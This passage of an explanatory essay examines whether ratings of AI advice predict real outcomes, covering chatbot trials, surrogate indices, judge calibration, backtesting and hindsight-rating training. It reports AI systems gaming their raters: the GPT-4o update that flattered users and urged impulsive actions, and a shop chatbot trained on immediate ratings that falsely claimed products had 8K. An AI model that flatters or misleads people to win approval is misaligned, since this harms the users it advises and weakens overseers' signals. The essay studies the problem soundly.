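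In the British trial, by contrast, giving the model personal information raised the share of participants who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and well-being at follow-up was slightly higher. The two studies used different models and kinds of personal information, so they don't contradict each other. But a developer relying on the first day's ratings would have dropped personalisation, which the results three weeks later supported.

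### An app that seemed to help students

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported better results in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*. They randomly assigned 486 American students to either get access to Flourish, a well-being app with an AI chatbot, or join a waiting list. The chatbot talks with students about how they feel and suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. After six weeks, the students with the app reported about a third of a standard deviation more positive emotion than those on the waiting list. Their loneliness also fell faster, and their sense of belonging grew. The researchers detected no effect on negative emotion, depression, anxiety or stress.

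The different control groups could explain much of the contrast with the British trial. Students on the waiting list got nothing new, so the app's measured effect includes any benefit from having a friendly app or expecting it to work. The British control group also had a pleasant conversation with a chatbot, which cancels out that kind of benefit. The app also repeatedly prompted students to do things over six weeks, while the British participants had a single conversation.

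The evidence for the app is not very strong either. Six of the eight main outcomes improved significantly relative to the control group, but their p-values were between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and another holds shares in it.

Flourish lets users rate their conversations, but the researchers chose not to collect usage data from the app and didn't compare ratings of its advice with the students' outcomes. At the end of the study, they asked students what using the app had been like, and 58% described an improvement in their well-being. They didn't ask the waiting-list group the same question, so it is hard to know how many students would have felt better after six weeks without the app.

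### The same advice with opposite results

Business advice has a more objective criterion, since a shop's takings don't depend on how its owner felt about the adviser. Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and their co-authors ran a field experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Some owners, chosen at random, got a business assistant built on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide.

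*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that an AI assistant had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%. If the two groups were the same size, the average gain would be about 2.5%, which a trial of this size could easily miss.

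Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference seems to come from which suggestions they carried out. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) attributes the losses to weaker owners following generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out. This explanation is less certain than the results, since nobody randomized which suggestions an owner acted on.

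If results depend on which suggestions an owner follows, seeing only the text of the advice is a serious limitation for a rater. Suppose a reply contains one excellent suggestion and two poor ones, and a rater gives it 7 out of 10. An experienced owner follows the excellent suggestion and earns more, while a struggling owner follows a poor one and loses money. Both owners' advice has the same score, so the score can't predict the difference between them. A better rater would have to score each suggestion separately or take into account who is asking. The trial's main results cover revenue and profit and include no ratings of the advice, so they don't show how well an actual rater would have done.

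To study whether ratings of advice predict outcomes, researchers need to know which suggestions people adopted. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes useful records from Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi and gives its clinicians feedback from an AI tool. For a set of cases, the records include the clinician's notes before the feedback, the feedback, and the final notes with any changes. With records like these, a researcher could rate adopted and ignored suggestions separately, then compare the ratings with how the patients fared.

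### A gap between averages is not a validity coefficient

None of these studies reports a correlation between ratings of advice and how much the advice helped.

| Study | People and delay | Ratings of the advice | Later outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 210 raters, no follow-up | Raters in advice-giving jobs | None | None |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 adults, 2–3 weeks | Participants and LLM judges | Following and well-being | Ratings with following only |
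| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 adults, 3 weeks | Participants | Social satisfaction | Group averages |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 adults, 5 days | Participants | Comfort asking others for advice | Group averages |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students, 6 weeks | Comments on the app | Emotional and social well-being | None |
| Otis and colleagues | 640 business owners | None in the main results | Revenue and profit | None |

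The sycophancy trial found a rating–outcome gap, meaning that the adviser with the higher average rating had the lower average outcome. A gap between two advisers is compatible with almost any correlation between ratings and outcomes, so it doesn't show that the ratings have zero or negative validity. In an invented example of this, six people each get a career plan from one of two advisers, and someone scores how well they are doing a year later.

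| Adviser | Rating of the plan | How the person is doing a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 8 | 4 |
| Flattering | 9 | 5 |
| Flattering | 10 | 6 |
| Neutral | 5 | 5 |
| Neutral | 6 | 6 |
| Neutral | 7 | 7 |

The flattering adviser's plans have an average rating of 9, compared with 6 for the neutral adviser's, but the people who took them are doing worse on average (5 compared with 6). The ratings predict outcomes perfectly within each adviser's plans, but across all six people their correlation with outcomes is −0.05. A developer using these ratings would always pick the best of one adviser's plans but would choose the wrong adviser.

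The opposite can also happen, as with the judge whose scores tracked which prompts get good answers but were a poor guide to the best answer for each prompt.

A trial that compares two advisers yields one difference in ratings and one difference in outcomes, however many people take part. Researchers would need many advisers to estimate a correlation from such differences, just as companies need results from many A/B tests. Researchers could instead relate each person's outcome to the rating of the advice that person got, but this raises other difficulties.

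### Who follows the advice, and what would have happened otherwise

People decide for themselves whether to follow advice. Comparing those who did with those who didn't therefore mixes two things:

followers' average − non-followers' average = effect of following on the followers + the difference the two groups would have had anyway

The British trial gives some indication of how large the second part can be. Followers' 0.11 advantage at follow-up may not all come from taking the advice, because their well-being had already improved by 0.05 more than that of the others by the end of the first session, before anyone could have acted on it. Among people who had talked about hobbies, followers had an even larger advantage at follow-up, 0.17. Perhaps people who were ready to make changes were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or perhaps some people give more positive answers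 in general.

Asking people whether the advice helped doesn't solve this problem. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who followed it rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't, and the gap was the same for personal advice and hobby suggestions.

If people mostly follow advice that they or a rater scored highly, researchers see few outcomes for low-scoring advice, which is another case of range restriction. People who know the score might also put more effort into a plan rated 9 than into the same plan rated 5. Better outcomes from that extra effort would then make the rater look valid.

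Researchers can't observe what would have happened if a person had chosen a different plan. If a rater scores retraining as an accountant above staying in teaching, and a teacher retrains and is miserable, the rater looks wrong. But the teacher might have been more miserable in the classroom. Best-of-n experiments don't have this problem, because researchers can score all the answers to a prompt.

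Outcomes also have many causes besides the advice. Well-being scores in the British trial correlated at 0.89 or more from one time to another, so a person's starting score accounts for at least 79% of the variation in the later one. Everything else that happened in those weeks, along with measurement error, accounts for at most 21%. If the ratings are unrelated to starting well-being, their correlation with the final score can't exceed √0.21, or about 0.46, even if the advice determined all the remaining variation. Adjusting for the starting score removes this limit, but illness, luck and other people's decisions still add noise.

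Researchers could deal with most of these problems by randomizing the advice:

1. Have the adviser write two or more plans for each person.
2. Have the rater score every plan, and keep the scores from the person.
3. Give each person one of their plans, chosen at random.
4. Measure the outcome for everyone, including those who ignore the plan.

The plans a person didn't get still have no outcomes, but chance alone decides which plan each person gets. Across many people, the higher-rated plans should therefore lead to better outcomes if the rater is any good. Keeping people who ignored their plan in the analysis avoids comparing followers with non-followers. It also counts against a plan that sounds excellent but that hardly anyone can stick to, which is reasonable because such a plan is of little use to most people.

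A trial would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.1, and about 3,140 to detect one of 0.05. In the British trial, roughly 1,950 people in the advice groups completed the follow-up, enough for the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.06. Researchers could get a rough estimate from that trial's transcripts by having outside raters score them and adjusting for participants' initial well-being. But each participant shaped their own conversation, so a correlation might still reflect the kind of person who gets good advice from a chatbot rather than the effect of the advice.

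The wait for outcomes is harder to reduce than the sample size. Three weeks is enough to find out whether someone has called their sister, but a career plan may take a year or more to succeed or fail, and by then the developer may have replaced both the adviser and the rater.

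## Checking raters when outcomes arrive too late

Suppose that in August 2025 researchers had begun a two-year randomized trial of career plans for teachers, with GPT-5 as the rater. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would retire GPT-5. It will shut the model down on 11 December 2026, 16 months after releasing it and before the trial would have ended.

| Date | The rater | The trial |
|---|---|---|
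| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | GPT-5 scores the plans and the teachers start on them |
| June 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-5's retirement | Most of the teachers are still studying |
| December 2026 | OpenAI shuts GPT-5 down | A few teachers have new jobs |
| August 2027 | Most developers have had no access for eight months | The two-year outcomes arrive |

By the time the researchers found out how well GPT-5's scores had predicted success, hardly anyone would be able to use it as a rater. They could hope its successor is at least as valid, but checking that the same way would take another two years.

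OpenAI will keep GPT-5.1 available for about as long as GPT-5 before shutting it down. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but sometimes as little as two weeks for previews. Developers can keep a downloaded rater for as long as they like, but its validity depends partly on the policy it rates, and they will still replace that policy.

Investment outcomes can take much longer to judge than career outcomes. Suppose an investor beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The investor's expected average lead would take 16 years to reach two standard errors above zero. Rating many investments at once shortens the wait only partly, because they tend to rise and fall together.

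### Why quick feedback tends to win

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) argued that machine learning will improve people's ability to reach goals they can measure quickly much more than their ability to reach other goals. A developer can let an AI adviser try thousands of ways of presenting a career plan and find out within minutes which ones people accept. The developer can't run the same search for presentations that leave people glad of the plan ten years later, because each trial would take a decade. Christiano worries that society will pursue the measurable goals well past the point where they still represent what people want.

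Tobias Baumann objected in a comment on the post that people and organisations already pursue whatever is easy to measure. He saw this as a limitation of current methods, since a generally intelligent system should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agreed that the problem isn't inherent to AI. He was describing what he thought was the most likely failure of methods that "try a bunch of things and do more of what works", and he suspected that overcoming it would in some sense require solving alignment.

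Both can be right about raters. A capable model might predict the long-term results of a career plan well just by reasoning about it, as a good careers adviser does. But a developer has to choose between that model and one that only writes convincing assessments. If the developer has only evidence that can be gathered quickly, the second model may look just as good or better.

### The GPT-4o update that users seemed to like

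OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how early signals misled the company about an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

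Before the release, the offline tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

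The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also looks at those ratings in its A/B tests, so the test partly measured what it had just trained the model to produce. This is criterion contamination, even though the ratings came from people. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures.

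The case supports both sides of the argument about Christiano's post. People chose to trust the numbers over the testers' doubts, as organisations did long before machine learning, but the flattery probably came in part from training on quick feedback.

OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it is easy to see in a conversation. If an update made the model's career advice slightly worse but kept the same pleasant tone, the company might not find out for years. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, promised broader evaluations and more ways for users to give direct feedback before a release. More user feedback would help only if it measured something other than whether people like the model.

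### Forecasting the late outcome from early ones

In the discussion under Christiano's post, John Maxwell asked why developers couldn't try many measurements and find out which one generalizes best. Economists have a formal method along these lines. Susan Athey and her co-authors described it in 2019 as the surrogate index, and Landesberg and Narayan built their method for calibrating LLM judges on it. The index is a forecast of the late outcome:

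f(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measurements, and X is what researchers knew about each person at the start. The right-hand side is the average late outcome among people with the same S and X. Researchers estimate f from an archive of older cases with known outcomes, then apply it to new cases that have only the early measurements.

Suppose the archive shows that 60% of people who enrolled on a course within three months had a new job two years later, compared with 10% of those who didn't enrol. In a new trial, 50% of people with highly rated plans enrol, and 30% of those with low-rated plans. The forecast success rates are then

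highly rated plans: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

low-rated plans: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

After three months, the researchers can estimate that highly rated plans will raise the success rate by 10 points.

This requires two main assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is Prentice's condition again, which says that people who started out alike and have the same early measurements do equally well whichever plan they got. Suppose the highly rated plans persuade more people to enrol by making the exams sound easy, and only 40% of those who enrol succeed. The real success rate is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%, the same as with low-rated plans, so the forecast gain does not occur.

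The second assumption, comparability, is that the early measurements predict the outcome the same way now as they did in the archive. If firms have since cut hiring and only 30% of those who enrol in either group find a job, the true gain is 4 points instead of 10. More data from the same archive wouldn't reveal either problem.

Adding measurements to the index can help with surrogacy, but only if they capture something the old ones missed. If the index included the first exam result, it would probably reflect that the highly rated plans had drawn in people who were likely to fail. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and an index of all three might still have favoured the flattering model, because flattery can raise each of them.

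The index also changes what a validity coefficient means. If ratings are related to the late outcome only through S and X, then

correlation with the outcome = correlation with the index × √(share of outcome variance that the index explains)

If a rater's scores correlate at 0.4 with an index that explains a quarter of the variation in outcomes (a correlation of 0.5), the scores' correlation with the outcomes is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A researcher who reported 0.4 as the criterion validity would overstate it by a factor of two.

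### Calibrating on a small sample of true outcomes

Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* is meant for outcomes that are expensive to measure. A cheap judge scores every answer, and researchers collect the true outcome for a small random sample. They fit a curve f that converts scores into expected outcomes and never falls as the score rises. The recommended version also takes the length of the answer into account, since judges often favour long answers. The estimated quality of a policy is then

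average of f(score) over all answers + average of (true outcome − f(score)) over the sampled answers

If the first average is 0.75 and the sampled answers turn out on average 0.02 worse than the curve predicts, the estimate is 0.73. For the second average, each answer's prediction comes from a curve fitted without that answer, so no answer influences its own prediction.

Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 prompts and five policies, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5's scores as the true outcomes. Scoring every answer with GPT-5 would cost about $55. Using GPT-5 scores for only 5% of one policy's answers, and the same curve for all five policies, cost $4.05, about one-fourteenth as much. The method ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly. Auditing the curve would initially add 10% to 20% to the cost.

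The average across all sample sizes was 94%, but the uncalibrated judge already reached 91%, so calibration did little for the ranking. Four of the ten pairs should be easy to rank because they included a policy designed to be unhelpful.

Calibration improved the confidence intervals much more. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw judge scores contained it in none of 50 runs, because the judge's bias shifted them away from the true value and the large sample made them too narrow to include it. Coverage rose to about 95% when the intervals used calibrated scores and accounted for uncertainty in the calibration curve.

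The curve may not hold for a new policy, so Landesberg and Narayan recommend an audit. Researchers collect 50 to 200 true outcomes for each policy and test whether the curve's errors average zero. Three policies passed. The unhelpful one failed because its calibrated scores were too high by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a policy fails, researchers using the method don't report an absolute score for it, though the calibrated scores still ranked the unhelpful policy last. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini also failed the audit when it judged its own programs.

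An audit of the average error can miss errors that cancel out. For example, the curve might overrate bad career plans and underrate good ones by the same amount, and the policy would still pass the audit. Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking the errors within each of ten score bands.

The main experiment used another model's scores as the true outcomes, so it shows how to save money but not time. If the outcome is a job two years from now, following up only 5% of the teachers still takes two years. Researchers could calibrate on the outcomes that have arrived so far, but those aren't a random sample. Someone who gets a job after six months has an outcome long before someone who is still looking.

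Landesberg and Narayan measured how much an unrepresentative calibration sample biases an estimate, using pairs of answers with a true win rate of about 51%. Calibrating on a sample with a 30% win rate biased the estimate by −0.14, and using a sample with a 70% win rate biased it by +0.14. A career study that calibrated on the first people to finish would probably make the plans look too good.

### How much a weaker judge can save

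Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved a limit on this kind of saving. They considered evaluations in which each answer is right or wrong, with a few true labels and any number of judge verdicts. The judge's verdicts can make the true labels worth more, but by a factor of no more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then ρ² can't exceed one half. The factor is then at most 2, so 1,000 true labels and unlimited verdicts are worth no more than 2,000 true labels.

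Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are right 85% of the time. The judge is less accurate than one that passes every answer without reading it, which would be right 90% of the time. Even if the judge catches every wrong answer and errs only by failing correct ones, ρ² is one third and the factor is 1.5.

Skipping the true labels is worse. If a judge agrees with the true labels 85% of the time, its average verdict can be up to 15 points too high for one model and 15 points too low for another. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points, but leading models often differ by one or two.

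Dorner and colleagues also give a case in which the ranking reverses completely. Suppose several models answer yes/no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score.

In experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, savings rarely exceeded a factor of two, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The limit also doesn't apply if judging is much easier than answering, as when a judge can check a proof it couldn't have found.

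Landesberg and Narayan reported a 14-fold saving compared with labelling every answer, rather than with labelling 5% and ignoring the judge. They also used labels from one policy to evaluate the other four, which gives unbiased estimates only if the curve carries over. If GPT-4.1-nano's scores correlate with GPT-5's at about 0.47, as they probably did in Landesberg's later study, the formula suggests that using the scores makes each label worth only about 1.28 labels. Most of the 14-fold saving must then come from the choice of comparison and the reuse of the curve.

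### Testing raters on the past

The plans and outcomes from a long trial remain useful after OpenAI has shut down the rater. In August 2027, researchers could have the newest raters score the original plans without seeing what happened to the teachers, and calculate validity coefficients the same day. Investors call this a backtest. It addresses the problem of obsolete raters because researchers can repeat it with each new one.

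The main assumption is that the rater has no access to the outcomes. Suppose a rater with no skill picks the better plan in 20% of pairs because those outcomes were in its training data, and picks at random in the rest. It will be right in 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60% of pairs. The formula that converts accuracy on pairs into a correlation then gives an apparent validity coefficient of about 0.31.

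Removing names and using private records prevent the model from recalling a particular case, but its training data may still include how the world changed. For example, a model trained on data up to 2025 might rate a 2019 plan to open a restaurant. Its training data covers the pandemic, even if it never mentions that restaurant, so the model can give the plan a lower score for a reason nobody could have given in 2019.

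The safest cases for checking a rater are those that began after its training data ended. Wen, Si and colleagues came close to this by using pairs of research ideas in which at least one idea was newer than the rater's training data. This rule works for outcomes that arrive within months, but for a two-year outcome it leaves only raters whose training data ended at least two years ago, and developers will have replaced many of those. A case could instead begin before the training data ends and finish afterwards, but then the training data may cover the early part of the case.

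In *ValueBlindBench*, a study from the finance AI firm Blossom AI, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tried to hide the period instead. They gave models 60 minutes of cryptocurrency prices at a time, without dates or anything that identified events, and had the models trade and explain their trades. Judges' scores for the explanations were almost the same in a period after the training cutoff as in earlier periods (a difference of −0.009 points, p = 0.86).

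That suggests the models didn't write better-sounding explanations for periods they might have remembered. It doesn't show that a backtest of the judges would be free of leakage, because the study never compared the scores with what the trades earned. Hiding dates also works better for a short price series than for a career plan, because little is left to rate once the year, occupation and place are removed.

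Even without leakage, developers can overfit to an archive by testing too many raters on it. With 100 past cases and 50 unrelated raters with no skill, the best rater's scores will, on average, show a correlation of about 0.22 with the outcomes by luck. Testing the chosen rater on a second archive that nobody used to choose it would reveal the overfitting. Backtests also assume that the future will resemble the past, as Schultzberg must assume when using a record of past A/B tests.

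### Rating advice after simulated consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show raters a simulation of the advice's consequences before they score it. They reason that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how useful it will be, and the adviser can influence that prediction, whereas someone rating in hindsight judges what happened after acting on the advice. If a separate model simulates the consequences without seeing the conversation, the adviser can't make them look better by describing them favorably.

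The main test was a simulated shop. A chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, such as televisions, while the customer had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, who chose one product or none and then compared two versions of the service. In the immediate condition, Llama judged right after the conversation. In the hindsight condition, it first found out whether the product met the customer's requirement.

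Liang and colleagues scored the real result with a fixed rule:

- nothing bought: 0
- a product that doesn't meet the requirement: −1
- a product that does: price of the cheapest suitable product / price paid

A customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable one costs $800 gets 0.8. The criterion therefore doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which is unusual in training experiments.

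The chatbots were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, trained with 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. With immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose throughout training while the real result fell below zero, meaning that customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and the real result rose together. In one example, none of three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two did, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

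Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. Liang and colleagues report that hindsight training also improved results for human participants. Models trained only on the shop also did better on general tests of truthfulness, but those trained on immediate ratings did worse than before training.

This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter a great deal. But the simulated customer learned whether the television had 8K, which was already a fact during the conversation. No one can look up whether a particular teacher will pass the accounting exams, so the simulator has to forecast it, and its forecast may be no better than the rater's.

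Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator do little harm, because they don't depend on what the adviser says and the adviser has no incentive to distort them. This independence removes the reward for deceiving people, but the adviser can still learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator predicts that 80% of teachers will pass the exams but only 50% do, training will push the adviser to recommend accountancy too often. The adviser could do this without saying anything false, and its hindsight ratings would look excellent.

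### Limiting what anyone may claim

The last response is to accept that the outcome is unknown and restrict what people say about the ratings. Chang and colleagues set rules for this before they collected any scores. Four models made 1,000 trading decisions and explained them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also among the four, then judged the explanations on six criteria from 1 to 5. Chang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5:

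| Average weighted kappa | What researchers may report |
|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | A ranking |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | A problem with the method, but no ranking |
| Below 0.2 | No ranking |

Overall agreement was 0.717, well above the threshold. Five of the six criteria also passed, with values from 0.60 to 0.94. Agreement was only 0.202 on the sixth, whether the explanation accounted for limits on cash, position size and borrowing. A reader who saw only the overall figure would have assumed the judges could assess this too.

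The wording of the criterion may be part of the problem. When Chang and colleagues reworded it to ask for explicit arithmetic and had GPT-5.5 rescore 120 decisions, the average score fell by 0.42 points and Claude lost first place on this criterion to Qwen3. They didn't check whether the three judges agreed more under the new wording.

All three judges ranked Claude first overall, and it stayed first when the scores it gave were left out. The judges disagreed on the order of the other three, so the rules allowed no ranking among them. The rules also allowed only a qualified claim about Claude, because of a test with 100 constructed explanations.

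Half of these explanations were long, confident and wrong. The judges gave them an average of 1.44, compared with 4.35 for ordinary explanations, so confident writing alone didn't earn a high score. The other half were correct but unhedged and at most 60 tokens long. They averaged 1.54, which is 2.81 points below ordinary explanations and almost as low as the wrong ones.

Chang and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for explanations shorter than about 60 tokens, but their other results make length unlikely to be the only cause. Gemini wrote 84% of its ordinary explanations in fewer than 60 tokens, compared with 3% for GPT-5.5, yet the two models' average scores differed by only 0.009 points. If shortness alone lowered scores by 2.81 points, Gemini would have scored more than 2 points below GPT-5.5. The constructed explanations may have left out content that the criteria cover. For example,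 one criterion is how well an explanation handles uncertainty, and these explanations contained no hedging. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a preference for style from a preference for complete coverage.

In either case, the judges marked down explanations that the researchers had written to be correct, and high agreement did not reveal this. The rules can stop someone from publishing a ranking that depends on the choice of judge, but they can't show that the top-ranked model makes better investments. Chang and colleagues say that they don't measure investment skill.

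### What agreement among raters can't supply

Each of these methods still depends on real outcomes at some point:

| Method | What it needs from real outcomes |
|---|---|
| Surrogate index | An archive of finished cases, and newer ones to check that the early signs still predict the same results |
| Calibration | A random sample of true outcomes, and an audit sample for each new policy |
| Backtesting | Outcomes that the rater can't have learned about in training |
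| Simulated consequences | Evidence that what the simulator predicts is what happens to people |
| Limits on claims | A check that the scores on which judges agree predict anything |

It is tempting to fill these gaps with a larger panel of judges, because more verdicts are cheap and immediate. Some simple algebra shows why that doesn't work. Suppose a share q of the variation in each judge's scores comes from true quality, a share c from a bias that all the judges have in common and that is unrelated to quality, and the rest from each judge's own noise. Then

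correlation between two judges = q + c

validity of one judge = √q

Agreement between judges gives us only the sum of q and c. A weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation when judges use the scale in the same way, so we can treat the 0.717 as a correlation. If the judges share no bias, c is zero and each judge has a validity of √0.717, or about 0.85. If shared bias accounts for all of the agreement, q is zero and so is each judge's validity. If q is 0.04 and c is 0.677, which also add up to 0.717, each judge's validity is 0.2.

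Adding judges averages out their separate noise but doesn't reduce the bias they share. In that last case, even an unlimited number of judges would raise the validity of the average score only from 0.2 to about 0.24. Human panels have the same weakness. In Dooskin's study, practitioners agreed with one another far better than they predicted the A/B test results.

Even a few outcomes can help show whether a rater's scores predict them strongly or not at all, which no number of verdicts can do. With 20 reliable outcomes, an observed correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 0.94, and an observed correlation of zero has one from −0.44 to 0.44, so the intervals don't overlap. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.2 from zero would take about 100 outcomes for a 50% chance of a significant result, and about 200 for an 80% chance.

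Developers who want those outcomes in two years have to start collecting cases now. They would need to store the advice, the early measurements and a way to contact people again, and to follow up a random sample of people, not only those with highly rated plans. The rater they use today may be retired by then, but they can test its replacements on the same cases as long as the records stay out of the training data.
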